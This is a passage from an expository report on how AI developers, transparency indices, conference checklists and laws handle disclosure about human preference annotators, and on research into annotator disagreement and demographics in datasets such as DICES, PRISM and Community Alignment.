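Even the fullest accounts of Llama and Gemini omit details about annotators. Meta described testing the people who wrote example answers on grammar, reading comprehension, writing style and sensitive topics. It is unclear whether the people who supplied the 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 took the same tests, and Meta gave neither their number nor their backgrounds. Google said it considered gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity in some data creation and evaluation projects, which may or may not have included preference comparisons. In the same report, Google mentioned guidelines on responsible sourcing but did not describe how it selected or trained annotators.

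The Claude 3 document, from 2024, is more specific about what annotators do. It says that several "data work platforms" engage and manage them, and that their tasks include choosing preferred answers for use in training. But it leaves out the details that made the 2022 paper valuable, such as how large the annotator groups were and who was in them. The Claude 4 document, from 2025, contains a similar statement.

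Developers disclosed less about their annotators as they collected more data. Chalkidis estimates that early projects collected 50,000 to 200,000 comparisons and that some later ones collected millions. The best-documented annotators are therefore the few dozen people who worked on relatively small projects in 2022.

The grades warrant some caution because one person designed the questions, searched the documents and assigned the grades, and because the audit contains several factual errors about the early papers. For example, it describes Anthropic's annotators as 68% White, but that figure covers only the 28 select respondents and omits the 115 in the general group, 82% of whom were White. The main finding doesn't depend on small differences between grades, though, because many of the later documents contain no information on these questions.

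The audit probably understates the decline at Google because it begins with Gemini and so omits the demographic figures in *LaMDA*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reach the second step on the scale of uptake, "disclosed once", for information on annotators' backgrounds. OpenAI disclosed this information for two projects, but not for GPT-4 and its successors.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

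The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the largest regular comparison of what AI companies disclose. Researchers at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) and other institutions have published it since 2023. A company earns one point for each of 100 indicators on which it discloses enough information. The indicators cover how a model is built and used, from training data and electricity use to the rules for its customers. Two researchers score each company independently, and in 2025 they agreed 89.4% of the time before discussing their differences.

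*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell sharply after rising the year before.

| Edition | Average score | Companies | Who prepared the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 | 10 | The Index team |
| 2024 | 58 | 14 | The companies |
| 2025 | 40.7 | 13 | The companies (7) and the Index team (6) |

These averages are hard to compare. In 2024, companies submitted their own reports for the first time and could include information they had never published. In 2025, the team replaced or rewrote most of the indicators and made several stricter, leaving only nine unchanged. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary of the results, adds that 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024.

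Roughly two thirds of the apparent decline in the Index's average score comes from changes in which companies it covered. The overall average fell 17 points from 2024 to 2025, while the average for the nine companies scored in both years fell about 6 points, from about 55 to 49. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI entered the Index in 2025 with scores between 14 and 32. Stricter indicators may explain some of the remaining decline.

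Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, Mistral's from 55 to 18 and OpenAI's from 49 to 35, while Writer's rose from 56 to 72 and IBM's from 64 to 95. The six companies that have appeared in every edition averaged about 7 points higher in 2025 than in 2023. The Index is therefore good evidence that some prominent developers became less open, but weak evidence that the industry as a whole did.

The total score is also a poor guide to what a company discloses about its annotators, because a company could score in the nineties without disclosing anything about them. In 2023, every company was opaque about the labour behind its data. The 2024 edition recorded more disclosure, partly because several companies stated that they did not use human labour to create training data. Those statements are real disclosures, but they provide no information about the annotators whom other companies employ.

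### Scores on human-made data

Three of the 2025 indicators directly concern data that people create for training:

- the five largest sources of new human-generated data
- the instructions the developer gives for producing it
- how the workers are paid, where they are located and what protections they have

None of the three indicators requires developers to disclose the number of annotators, their backgrounds or how often annotators disagreed, so a survey like the one for InstructGPT would not earn a point by itself. The third indicator does cover pay and protections, which the early demographic tables leave out.

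Under the scoring rules, a developer that lacks information because another company holds it can still earn the point by saying so and naming that company. It can generally also earn the point by clearly explaining that a contract forbids disclosure. These rules are fair to developers who don't control the records, but they mean that a company with full marks has not necessarily revealed what annotators are paid.

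The three indicators belong to a group of 12 on how companies acquire data. Each company's total for the group limits its possible score on the three.

| Company | Score on data acquisition (out of 12) | Possible score on human-made data (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 12 | 3 |
| AI21 Labs | 11 | 2 or 3 |
| Writer | 7 | 0 to 3 |
| Google | 4 | 0 to 3 |
| Meta | 4 | 0 to 2 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 0 to 2 |
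| Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek | 2 each | 0 to 2 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0 | 0 |

Meta's maximum is 2 because it lost the point for instructions. Wan and colleagues list this among the disclosures that Meta made in 2024 but no longer made for Llama 4. The change is small, but it directly concerns annotators and does not depend on which companies the Index covers.

Anthropic received at least one of its three points for listing its methods of acquiring data, which is a broader disclosure than information about annotators. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* cites a passage in the Claude 4 system card that mentions "data-labeling services and paid contractors", along with web pages, users who had opted in and data that Anthropic generated itself. The passage shows that people outside the company contributed to the training data, but not who they were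 or how much they contributed.

IBM is the only company certain to have met all three indicators. Its example shows that a developer can satisfy the Index's requirements and still sell models, although IBM's Granite models are much smaller than the leading systems. IBM put the total cost of one Granite model at about $10 million. A developer with a larger and more complicated supply chain would have to do more work to produce the same information, and might have more to lose by publishing it.

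### Why companies that sell to businesses scored higher

The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues classify these three and Amazon as enterprise-focused because they let other companies use their models in software but offer no consumer app for the models. On indicators about how companies build their models, including data and computing, these four averaged about five times as many points as the others.

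Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers have more reason to ask about training data than someone using a chatbot to plan a holiday. A bank that builds a service on another company's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it may want assurances about the training data before signing a contract. IBM advertises its models partly as trustworthy, which makes disclosure useful for sales.

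Differences in who wrote the reports confound this comparison. All four enterprise-focused companies wrote their own, while the Index team prepared the reports for six of the other nine. Companies that write their own reports can reveal information no outsider could find, and their scores were about twice as high on average. But this probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Among the seven companies that wrote their own reports, the four enterprise-focused ones averaged 8 out of 12 on data acquisition, while Google, Meta and OpenAI averaged 3.

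Amazon is the main counterexample, as it scored only 2 out of 12. The sample may also leave out other enterprise-focused companies that prefer secrecy, because ten of the companies the team contacted did not take part, and one said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for enterprise-focused companies. Business customers may reward disclosure, but their influence doesn't seem strong enough to produce it reliably.

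### Possible reasons for the decline

Chalkidis suggests three reasons why OpenAI and Anthropic stopped publishing details about their annotators: developers shifted their attention to new capabilities, they had nothing new to report about human feedback, and they increasingly replaced annotators' judgments with AI feedback. Chalkidis gives these reasons more weight than secrecy, the most obvious explanation, but does not rule it out.

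The Index contains more direct evidence for secrecy than the audit had. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic replied that the information was "proprietary and not disclosed publicly to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google attributed some of its omissions about training data to the risk of data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material where a developer will collect it. Both explanations could reasonably apply to vendors' names or detailed instructions, but they are much less convincing for annotators' ages or education, which would be of little use to a competitor or an attacker.

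The newer documents emphasize capabilities, which fits a shift of attention away from annotators. Probably nobody responsible for these documents considered information about annotators important enough to collect and check. Lack of space cannot explain the omission, since a table of annotators' backgrounds takes up less than a page and Chalkidis found some of the relevant information in the appendices of documents about 100 pages long.

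The GPT-4 report gives some support to the idea that there was nothing new to report, since it refers readers to OpenAI's earlier work and briefly describes the same process. The method may well have stayed similar, but the annotators probably changed. A 2022 survey of 19 contractors does not describe the people who worked on GPT-4, let alone GPT-5.

AI feedback could explain part of the decline, since a developer that uses fewer annotators has less to describe. Meta reported that most of the training data for Llama 3 came from models. However, the Llama 4 document still mentions human-generated data from vendors, and the Claude 4 document describes work by annotators. Some human work therefore continued after the detailed descriptions stopped. Chalkidis calls the omission "labor obfuscation" and points out that the audited documents do not acknowledge the large annotation workforces, mainly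 in poorer countries, that journalists have reported on since 2023.

The latest document in the audit is for GPT-5, from August 2025, and the Index assessed the flagship models that companies had chosen as of May 2025. Neither therefore shows whether developers resumed publishing details about annotators in 2026.

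## Conference checklists and laws that require disclosure

Developers who stopped describing their annotators broke no rule, because a company can publish a system card in any form it likes. But a conference can refuse a paper that lacks certain information, and a government can fine a company that withholds it. Conferences acted first and have had some effect on academic papers. The laws mostly concern training data in general.

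### How recommendations became submission rules

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, with more than 9,400 submissions in 2020, introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019 and a required broader impacts statement in 2020. In 2021 it combined and expanded them into a single Paper Checklist. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), that year's program chairs, explain in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that they took ideas, and in some cases exact wording, from earlier work that included datasheets and model cards. One of the chairs, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, had co-written *Datasheets for Datasets*. As at Google, a recommendation spread partly because someone who helped write it gained a say in the rules.

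The chairs put the questions into the paper template, hoping that authors would see them early enough to act on them. Every submission needed a completed checklist, but accepted papers could omit it from the published version. NeurIPS (2026) now rejects papers that lack a checklist without reviewing them, and publishes the answers with the accepted papers.

One of the 16 questions in the 2026 NeurIPS checklist is about crowdsourcing and research with human subjects. Authors must state whether the paper includes the full instructions, screenshots where applicable, and details of any compensation. In an undated copy of the checklist, probably from an earlier year, NeurIPS asks more specifically for the estimated hourly wage and the total amount spent on participants.

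NeurIPS also sets a minimum for pay, but two of its documents define it differently. The checklist guidelines use the minimum wage in the country of the "data collector", while the handbook for authors and reviewers (NeurIPS, 2026) uses the minimum hourly rate in the region where the work is carried out. The two minimums are very different if a US university counts as the data collector and hires annotators in the Philippines.

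The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society for research on language technology, introduced its own checklist in 2022. ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist*, which authors complete when they submit a paper to the society's shared review system, is largely based on the NeurIPS one but has a longer section on annotators. It covers:

- the full text of the instructions, including any warnings about risks
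- how the researchers recruited and paid people, and whether the pay was adequate for where they live
- whether and how people consented to the use of their data
- whether an ethics board approved the data collection
- the annotators' basic demographic and geographic characteristics

These questions resemble the ones in CrowdWorkSheets more than those in a datasheet, but they leave out how many annotators took part, what training they had and how the researchers handled disagreement. The guidance on the demographic question is also confusing. It recommends a data statement, following Bender and Friedman, but describes one that covers the "author population", meaning the people who wrote the texts. A researcher who followed it literally could describe the people who wrote a set of tweets and omit the people who labelled them.

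Neither checklist requires disclosure about annotators. ACL Rolling Review rejects submissions that systematically fail to give either the relevant section numbers or a justification, but it accepts "No" with a reason. The NeurIPS rule is similar. A company that submitted a paper on a new reward model could probably answer that its vendor's contract keeps pay rates confidential, and reviewers would have no procedural ground for rejecting the paper, though they may consider the answer in their overall judgment.

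Beygelzimer and colleagues were deliberately lenient because they wanted to place little burden on authors and to reward them for admitting limitations. Penalizing "No" would give authors a reason to answer "Yes" and point to a vague sentence. As a result, the conferences required authors to consider the recommendations but not to follow them.

### Stricter rules for dataset papers

NeurIPS demands more from researchers whose main contribution is a dataset. They submit to a separate track, Evaluations and Datasets, previously called Datasets and Benchmarks (NeurIPS, 2026). They already had to supply a Croissant file, which describes the dataset in a standard format that software can read. In May 2026, *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026) announced that the file must also cover the dataset's limitations,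 possible biases, intended uses and other matters of responsible use.

The NeurIPS (2026) hosting guidelines list the required entries. The entry on how the dataset was made covers the labelling scheme, the instructions to annotators, quality control, the people, models and platforms involved and, where available, how often annotators agreed. Omitting required information "may constitute grounds for rejection", a heavier penalty than the general checklist sets for answering "No".

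NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, an online form for completing the file, gives more detailed guidance. It instructs authors to describe the team's affiliations, language background and location, as well as the platform, screening criteria and pay for crowdsourced work. Its example of a well-described bias is annotators who came mainly from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada and mostly had higher education. If authors followed all of this for a set of preference comparisons, readers would know roughly as much about the annotators as they do about InstructGPT's.

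How fully authors will follow this requirement is uncertain. Details about annotators go into a free-text description, so software can check that an author has written something but not whether it answers the question. The slides for *SonyAITalk ResponsibleAI with Croissant* list a dedicated field for annotators' demographics in the wider Croissant vocabulary, but NeurIPS did not make that field compulsory. Dataset platforms such as Hugging Face generate the technical part of the file automatically and leave the rest to the author. That division of labour had poor results for model cards, but a conference can refuse a paper if the author leaves the rest blank.

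The larger limitation is that developers can release a model without publishing at these conferences, although academic groups and many researchers at companies need such publications. InstructGPT appeared at NeurIPS in 2022, when the checklist was already in force. But OpenAI had released the paper, with its survey of annotators, before the submission deadline, so the checklist cannot have prompted the survey. OpenAI published the GPT-4 report outside any conference. The dataset rules apply only to people who want to share their data, and most developers keep their feedback data private.

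### Measuring eight years of papers

There is now good evidence on whether the checklists changed academic practice. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined how natural language processing (NLP) papers published between 2018 and 2025 described their annotators. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers from six ACL conferences and journals for 34 terms such as "crowdworker" and "human evaluation". Of the 1,995 papers they found, 1,603 contained annotation they could analyse.

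Many papers use annotators for more than one purpose, so the study counted tasks. A task is a set of judgments for which annotators follow the same instructions on the same data. If one group labels tweets for sentiment and then for political stance under separate instructions, that counts as two tasks. The 1,603 papers contained 2,667 tasks. In 353 of these (13%), annotators compared or ranked items, as they do for a reward model. The study does not separate comparisons used to train a model from those used only to test one.

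Reading so many papers by hand would have been expensive, so the researchers used a language model. First, twelve of the researchers and their colleagues coded 72 tasks from 41 papers by hand, at an estimated cost of €6,300 in staff time. At least two people read each paper, and they settled their disagreements to produce a final set of answers. The researchers then tested six models against these answers and chose the best, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to read the full collection for €8,300.

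The model matched the final answers 79.9% of the time, and two people working independently matched each other 79.2% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for complete agreement, was 0.606 for the model and 0.585 for people. This comparison slightly favors the model because people had already discussed and corrected the final answers. Against the individual, uncorrected answers, the model's raw agreement was 74.8% and its alpha was 0.602. The model was therefore roughly as reliable as a person on a task that people found difficult.

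The study's figures for demographics and pay are more reliable than those for expertise. The model's answers matched the final answers 97% of the time on whether a paper reported age or gender, 81% on pay, 72% on whether it released usable instructions, and only 53% on the annotators' level of expertise. Two people agreed no more often on expertise.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues also checked their search terms against a random sample of 3,000 papers from the same conferences and years. Where the two collections differed significantly, the average gap was 5.2 percentage points and the largest was 18, so the exact percentages may not hold for all NLP papers. The change over time is more reliable, provided the search terms skewed the selection of early and late papers in the same way.

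### How the study scores a paper

The study scores each task by dividing the number of details reported by the number that apply. Ten details, including recruitment, pay, instructions, training and the number of annotators, apply to every task. Up to six more depend on the task, because it would be unfair, for example, to penalise a paper for not reporting agreement between annotators when only one person did the work.

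Suppose crowdworkers compare pairs of model answers about cooking, and 15 details apply. The paper reports nine of them:

- how the researchers recruited and screened the crowdworkers (two details)
- their training, expertise and pay (three)
- the number of pairs and how many people judged each pair (two)
- the measure of agreement and its value (two)

It omits the instructions, the annotators' education and language proficiency, the number of annotators, the number of pairs each annotator judged, and whether the researchers discarded any poor work. The score is 9/15, or 0.60.

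Suppose instead that the answers are about sexist jokes. The study treats such subjects as subjective and scores the paper on five more details: age, gender, country of origin, country of residence and political orientation. If the paper reports none of them, its score falls to 9/20 = 0.45, even though the researchers described their work the same way. The lower score is reasonable because readers need more information to interpret the result. But a rising share of subjective tasks can lower the average without any paper becoming less open.

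The score gives every detail the same weight, so a paper gains as much by stating how many pairs it used as by publishing its instructions. As worded, the scoring rules also ignore how researchers settled disagreements unless the annotation was open-ended. The score for a preference comparison would therefore leave out this detail, which matters a great deal to the people whose views a majority vote removes.

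### More disclosure, but no clear jump in 2022

Kunilovskaya and colleagues tested the ACL checklist with an interrupted time series. This method fits a line to the scores from before a change, extends it, and compares it with the scores from afterwards. If a rule works, scores could jump suddenly, start rising faster, or both.

The average score rose steadily from 2018 to 2021. It shifted up modestly in 2022, and the trend was flatter afterward. The researchers found no evidence that the checklist led to a substantial immediate improvement.

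The study's comparison of 2018–2021 with 2022–2025 looks much more encouraging. The share of tasks with no information on pay fell from 62.5% to 36.7%. The share with usable instructions rose from 20.1% to 39.8%, the share that reported annotators' ages from 0.8% to 7.3%, and the share that reported gender from 1.0% to 8.3%. The study finds the falls in non-reporting of age and gender significant, but it reports no significance test for the increases in reporting, presumably because the early counts were so small (six and eight tasks out of 766).

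Both results can hold because they answer different questions. The before-and-after comparison measures whether papers improved, while the time series measures whether they improved more than the earlier trend would predict. Invented scores show the difference:

| Year | Score | Score if the earlier trend had continued |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.40 | |
| 2019 | 0.43 | |
| 2020 | 0.46 | |
| 2021 | 0.49 | |
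| 2022 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| 2023 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 2024 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 2025 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

In this example, the average rises by 0.10, from 0.445 in the first four years to 0.545 in the last four. Had the earlier trend continued, it would have risen by 0.12, to 0.565. The new rule coincides with a tiny jump followed by slower progress.

The checklist may still have kept scores rising when they would otherwise have stalled. The continued trend is only a guess about what would have happened without it, and a straight line is probably too optimistic because researchers tend to add the easy details first. By 2018–2021 they already reported recruitment for about 87% of tasks, which left little room for further gains there. The study cannot rule out this effect because no comparable group of ACL conferences went without the checklist.

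Kunilovskaya and colleagues suggest that the checklist may have formalised habits that were already spreading, partly through the NeurIPS checklist of the year before. The results for individual conferences fit this idea. EMNLP, a large ACL conference on empirical methods, had fairly high scores throughout. ACL's main conference and NAACL, its North American counterpart, started much lower but had nearly caught up by 2022, and then all three levelled off at similar scores. A checklist could help keep conferences at a common standard even if it didn't raise the best of them. The checklist's start date is also imprecise, because the conferences adopted it and the shared review system on different schedules.

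Another possible explanation is that the mix of tasks changed. After 2022, many more papers used people to evaluate the output of language models, and these papers describe their annotators less fully than papers that build datasets. However, the trend flattened for both kinds of paper at about the same time. Subjective tasks also became more common, rising from about 16% to 22% of the total. If each scored 0.15 lower, as in the invented example, the increase would lower the average by only about 0.01.

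### Whether the checklist's own questions improved most

If the checklist mattered, the details it covers should have improved more than the others. The study's tables allow a rough test.

| Detail reported | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 | In the checklist's section on annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay, or that the work was unpaid | 37.5% | 63.3% | Yes |
| Usable instructions | 20.1% | 39.8% | Yes |
| Country of residence | 11.9% | 14.7% | Yes |
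| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% | Yes |
| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% | Yes |
| Number of annotators | 49.5% | 68.4% | No |
| Language proficiency | 17.6% | 26.2% | No |
| Training | 12.9% | 21.0% | No |
| Annotators per item | 68.9% | 63.2% | No |

Reporting of pay and instructions improved most, and the checklist has explicit questions about both. But reporting of the number of annotators improved almost as much as reporting of instructions, although the checklist has no question about it, and reporting of country of residence barely changed even though the checklist covers it. This is some evidence that the checklist helped, mainly with pay, but it is weak because these figures, like the other before-and-after comparisons, include any trend that already existed.

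The study's figure for reporting pay includes tasks where the paper states that annotators were volunteers or where the researchers did the work themselves. The share of these unpaid tasks rose from 9.0% to 15.3%. The share that gave a specific amount, which readers need to judge whether pay was fair, rose from 18.1% to 31.8%, but more than two thirds of the later tasks still gave no amount.

The coding rules account for most of the apparent rise in reporting of annotators' education, from 22.2% to 47.0%. The model was instructed to mark education as reported whenever a paper called its annotators experts, and the use of experts nearly doubled. If the model always followed this rule, tasks that reported education for annotators not called experts rose only from about 3% to 10% of all tasks.

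Papers on subjects such as hate speech and bias, where annotators' demographics matter most, did not report more about their annotators overall than other papers, though they mentioned native speakers somewhat more often. Age and gender are still reported for only 7–8% of tasks, five years after Prabhakaran and colleagues asked for such information. Kunilovskaya and colleagues accept that privacy is sometimes a good reason to omit these details, and that researchers should not collect sensitive data they don't need.

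### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act is the clearest case of a documentation proposal becoming law. Annex IV sets out the technical file that a company must prepare for a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants. The text on the European Commission's help site lists "datasheets" describing where the training data came from, how the company obtained and selected it, and its "labelling procedures". A company would have to describe how people labelled the data, but this passage does not mention the labellers' pay or backgrounds.

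The company gives the file to the authorities but does not have to publish it. The requirement does not cover chatbots as such, because the Act's high-risk category depends mainly on what a system is for. A firm that built a hiring tool on a general-purpose model would need the file, but the model's developer would hold the records on the feedback data. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and the later one covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

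Separate duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and these do cover the models behind chatbots. Developers must keep technical documentation, and those who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice can use its Model Documentation Form. The form is more relevant here than Annex IV because developers must describe how they obtained and selected their data, including the methods and resources used to annotate it. The EU's AI Office and national authorities can request this information, but the public cannot.

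Developers must also publish a summary of the content they used for training, using a European Commission template. The template groups this content by source, such as public datasets, licensed data, websites, users and other models. It mainly addresses copyright holders' concerns, and a developer can complete it without mentioning who annotated the data.

California's AB 2013, which passed in 2024 and took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data on their websites. Among other things, they must state whether they bought or licensed the data, whether it contains personal information, and how they cleaned or modified it. For labelled datasets, they must describe the types of labels but do not have to describe the people who applied them.

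| Requirement | What it covers on annotation | Who sees the answer | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex IV | Labelling procedures | Authorities | Duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU code, Model Documentation Form | Methods and resources for annotation | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Commission can fine developers who breach the underlying duty, since August 2026 |
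| EU public summary | No question about annotators | Everyone | Same powers, but models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
| California AB 2013 | Types of labels | Everyone | No penalty in the law itself |

The Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In California, enforcement would have to rely on more general laws, such as those against unfair business practices.

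The answers to the two requirements that cover how people annotate data are confidential, and the two requirements with public answers include no questions about the annotators. An outside auditor who repeated Chalkidis's review would therefore learn little more from the public documents about who judged a model's answers. A regulator could learn much more, depending on how it interprets the code's phrase about the "resources" used for annotation. A developer could give the number, location and pay of its annotators, or only the names of its vendors and the software they used.

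## Recruiting more varied annotators and keeping their disagreements

A checklist can make researchers describe their annotators, but they still decide whom to hire and how to combine the answers. One further recommendation is to recruit annotators from a wider range of backgrounds. Another, which Prabhakaran and colleagues made in 2021, is to keep each person's judgment instead of merging everyone's into one majority label.

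Neither recommendation achieves much without the other. If a developer recruits widely but keeps only the majority's answer, it will usually discard the judgments of the people it made an effort to include. *Dealing with Disagreements* points out that annotators with lived experience of a subject are so rare on general crowdwork platforms that the others would outvote them. If a developer keeps every judgment but recruits 40 people with similar backgrounds, it learns only how those 40 people differ.

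### What a majority label loses

Suppose that 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and a developer asks five people at random. A wins if at least three of them choose it, which has a probability of

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

The developer therefore records A about 68% of the time and B about 32%. When the label is A, it doesn't show that 40% prefer B, because 3–2 and 5–0 votes produce the same label. In this example, about half the A labels come from 3–2 votes and only about one in nine from unanimous votes.

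Asking more people makes the loss worse. With 101 annotators, A wins about 98% of the time. This helps if A is correct, since a large panel rarely gets the answer wrong, but it is a drawback if 40% of people simply want a different answer.

A developer can avoid this by training on the share of votes. If s is the share of annotators who chose A, and p is the reward model's predicted probability that an annotator prefers A, the error that training tries to reduce is

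−s ln p − (1 − s) ln(1 − p)

With a majority label, s is always 1 or 0. With vote shares, a 3–2 vote gives s = 0.6, and the error is smallest when p is also 0.6. Training then stops pushing the two scores apart. Over many pairs with the same 60–40 split, the methods give these results:

| Training data | Average target for A | Reward gap (rA - rB) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | 0.60 | +0.41 |
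| Majority of 5 | 0.68 | +0.77 |
| Majority of 101 | 0.979 | +3.8 |

Training on every vote separately has the same effect as training on vote shares, because averaging the separate errors gives the formula above. OpenAI collected a single vote on most InstructGPT comparisons, so this practice didn't exaggerate the majority in this way.

Even with vote shares, the reward model gives A the higher score, so the language model still learns to produce A, though less strongly. Vote shares also don't show whether the same people are in the minority each time. To find that out, a developer needs to know who made each judgment.

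*Dealing with Disagreements* tested a method that trains on each annotator's labels. All annotators share one language model, but each has a separate output layer that predicts that person's label. To classify a new text, the system predicts every annotator's label and takes the majority vote. On seven tasks, one on hate speech and six on emotions, this worked as well as or better than training on majority labels. The spread of the predicted votes also matched real disagreement better than standard measures of uncertainty did, so it could help developers decide which texts to send to a human moderator.

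The method needs a lot of data from each person. The 18 annotators in the hate speech dataset labelled an average of about 4,800 texts each. The method would probably suit a small, stable team like InstructGPT's better than a crowd of thousands who each contribute a few dozen judgments.

### How much annotators' backgrounds matter

Annotators' backgrounds affect their judgments, but how much depends on the task. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) recruited 1,484 Americans for four language tasks, using samples that matched the US population by sex, age and race. In one task, 262 people rated how offensive Reddit comments were on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers then used a statistical model to compare ratings of the same comment while adjusting for the annotators' other traits.

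| Comparison | Difference in offensiveness rating |
|---|---|
| Black and White annotators | Black annotators 0.29 higher |
| Hispanic and White annotators | Hispanic annotators 0.30 lower |
| Ages 60–64 and 18–25 | Older annotators 0.31 higher |
| Women and men | No significant difference |
| Graduate degree and high school | No significant difference |

Differences of about 0.3 points are modest, but they could change the label of a comment close to the cut-off for removal.

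Pei and Jurgens also compared their ratings with the comments' original scores. The correlation was 0.66 for White annotators and about 0.4 for Black and Asian annotators, which they interpret as a sign that the original annotators were mostly White. This evidence is weaker than it looks because each comment had fewer than nine ratings, and in a sample that mirrors the US population, probably only about one of those came from a Black annotator. Averages of so few ratings are noisy, and noise lowers a correlation even when people agree.

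Background also mattered in a task with correct answers. When 459 people answered questions about a passage, those with graduate degrees scored 0.06 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those who had finished only high school. Some differences by race and age were larger, and Pei and Jurgens point out that these differences mirror unequal access to education and economic opportunity. Keeping the disagreement would be a mistake in this task, because the passage determines which answers are correct. A developer would do better to check the answers or test annotators' reading skills.

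For some subjective tasks, a majority label works reasonably well. Prabhakaran and colleagues found that when annotators judged whether a text expressed joy, the majority label matched most of them about equally well, but the match was less even for disgust.

The largest difference by race comes from a study in which annotators labelled tweets as sexist or not. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) reports that the odds of a "sexist" label were 5.5 times as high for Black annotators as for White ones, and 0.46 times as high for Latino annotators. If a White annotator had a 50% chance of calling a tweet sexist, these ratios imply a chance of about 85% for a comparable Black annotator and 32% for a Latino one. If the White annotator's chance were 1%, the Black annotator's would be only about 5%. Tweets near the 50% mark were probably uncommon,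 because differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variation in labels. Demographics and unexplained error together accounted for the other 8%.

A common objection to recruiting by demographic group is that age or race is a poor guide to what someone thinks, and the evidence mostly supports this. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) analyses about 101,000 safety ratings of chatbot conversations by 252 annotators, from the data behind DICES, a Google dataset. Race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection together explained 28% of the variation. That figure probably overstates the influence of demographics, because the phases also differed in which conversations annotators rated and which countries they lived in.

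The rater's identity and the conversation being rated together explained 59% of the variation, and adding demographic information raised this only to 60%. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) cites other work that found differences between individuals were often larger than differences between groups, and that warned against inferring a person's views from a group average.

Demographics can still be useful for recruitment, because a developer doesn't know what people think before hiring them. Quotas by age or ethnicity are a crude way to find people whom the usual platforms miss. Once those people have made some judgments, those judgments are a much better guide to their views than their demographics.

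The law can complicate this kind of recruitment. OpenAI could not legally choose InstructGPT's contractors by demographic group, yet Google set targets by age and ethnicity for American annotators in DICES. Different legal advice or contracts might explain this.

Privacy is another reason for caution, but many people are willing to describe their backgrounds. More than 95% of the annotators in the offensiveness study completed the voluntary questionnaire, though 44 of the 252 in the Google analysis did not report their race or ethnicity.

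A developer can also group annotators without asking about sensitive personal traits. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters annotators who tend to agree with each other and models each cluster's perspective. However, this method can't reveal a viewpoint that nobody in the pool holds.

### Three datasets that follow the advice

Researchers have built several datasets to put these recommendations into practice. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected judgments on the safety of a chatbot's replies. Most of them worked at Google, and they included Prabhakaran and Díaz, two of the three people who made the recommendations in 2021. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had people hold live conversations with 21 models and score the answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduced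 Community Alignment, a much larger dataset of preference comparisons built mostly at Meta.

| | DICES | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 173 in one set, 123 in another | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Countries | US and India | 75 countries of birth | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India |
| Size | 990 and 350 conversations | 8,011 conversations | 233,319 comparisons |
| Task | Judge whether a reply is safe | Score answers from 1 to 100 | Choose the best of four answers |
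| Annotators per item | 60–70 and 123 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

For the smaller DICES set, Google wanted equal numbers of people from 12 groups, one for each combination of three age groups and four racial or ethnic groups, but did not quite achieve this. After the researchers removed 19 people for careless work, 49 of the remaining 104 belonged to Generation Z, the youngest age group. All 104 judged the same 350 conversations, so differences between groups cannot come from differences in the material.

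PRISM has more varied annotators and prompts but lacks this overlap. Kirk and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. In the UK and the US, they used samples of about 300 people that roughly matched the census, and they ran separate studies in 33 other countries. Annotators wrote their own prompts, some about their values and some about controversial subjects, and received no guidelines on what counted as a good answer. The sample was still disproportionately White, Western and educated, and everyone spoke English.

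The choice of annotators affected which models ranked highest in PRISM. One small Llama model fell seven places when the ranking used only ratings from people in Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven places when it used only ratings from people in Africa. Some of this movement is probably chance, because the rankings also varied a lot between random groups of 100 people.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated what happens when one group chooses a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew 100 people from a group, found the model those people rated highest, and checked how well it suited others. In the US sample, panels of men made worse choices for the whole population than representative panels. Panels of White people seemed to make better choices for the population on average, but worse ones for people who were not White. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would therefore have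 preferred the all-White panel.

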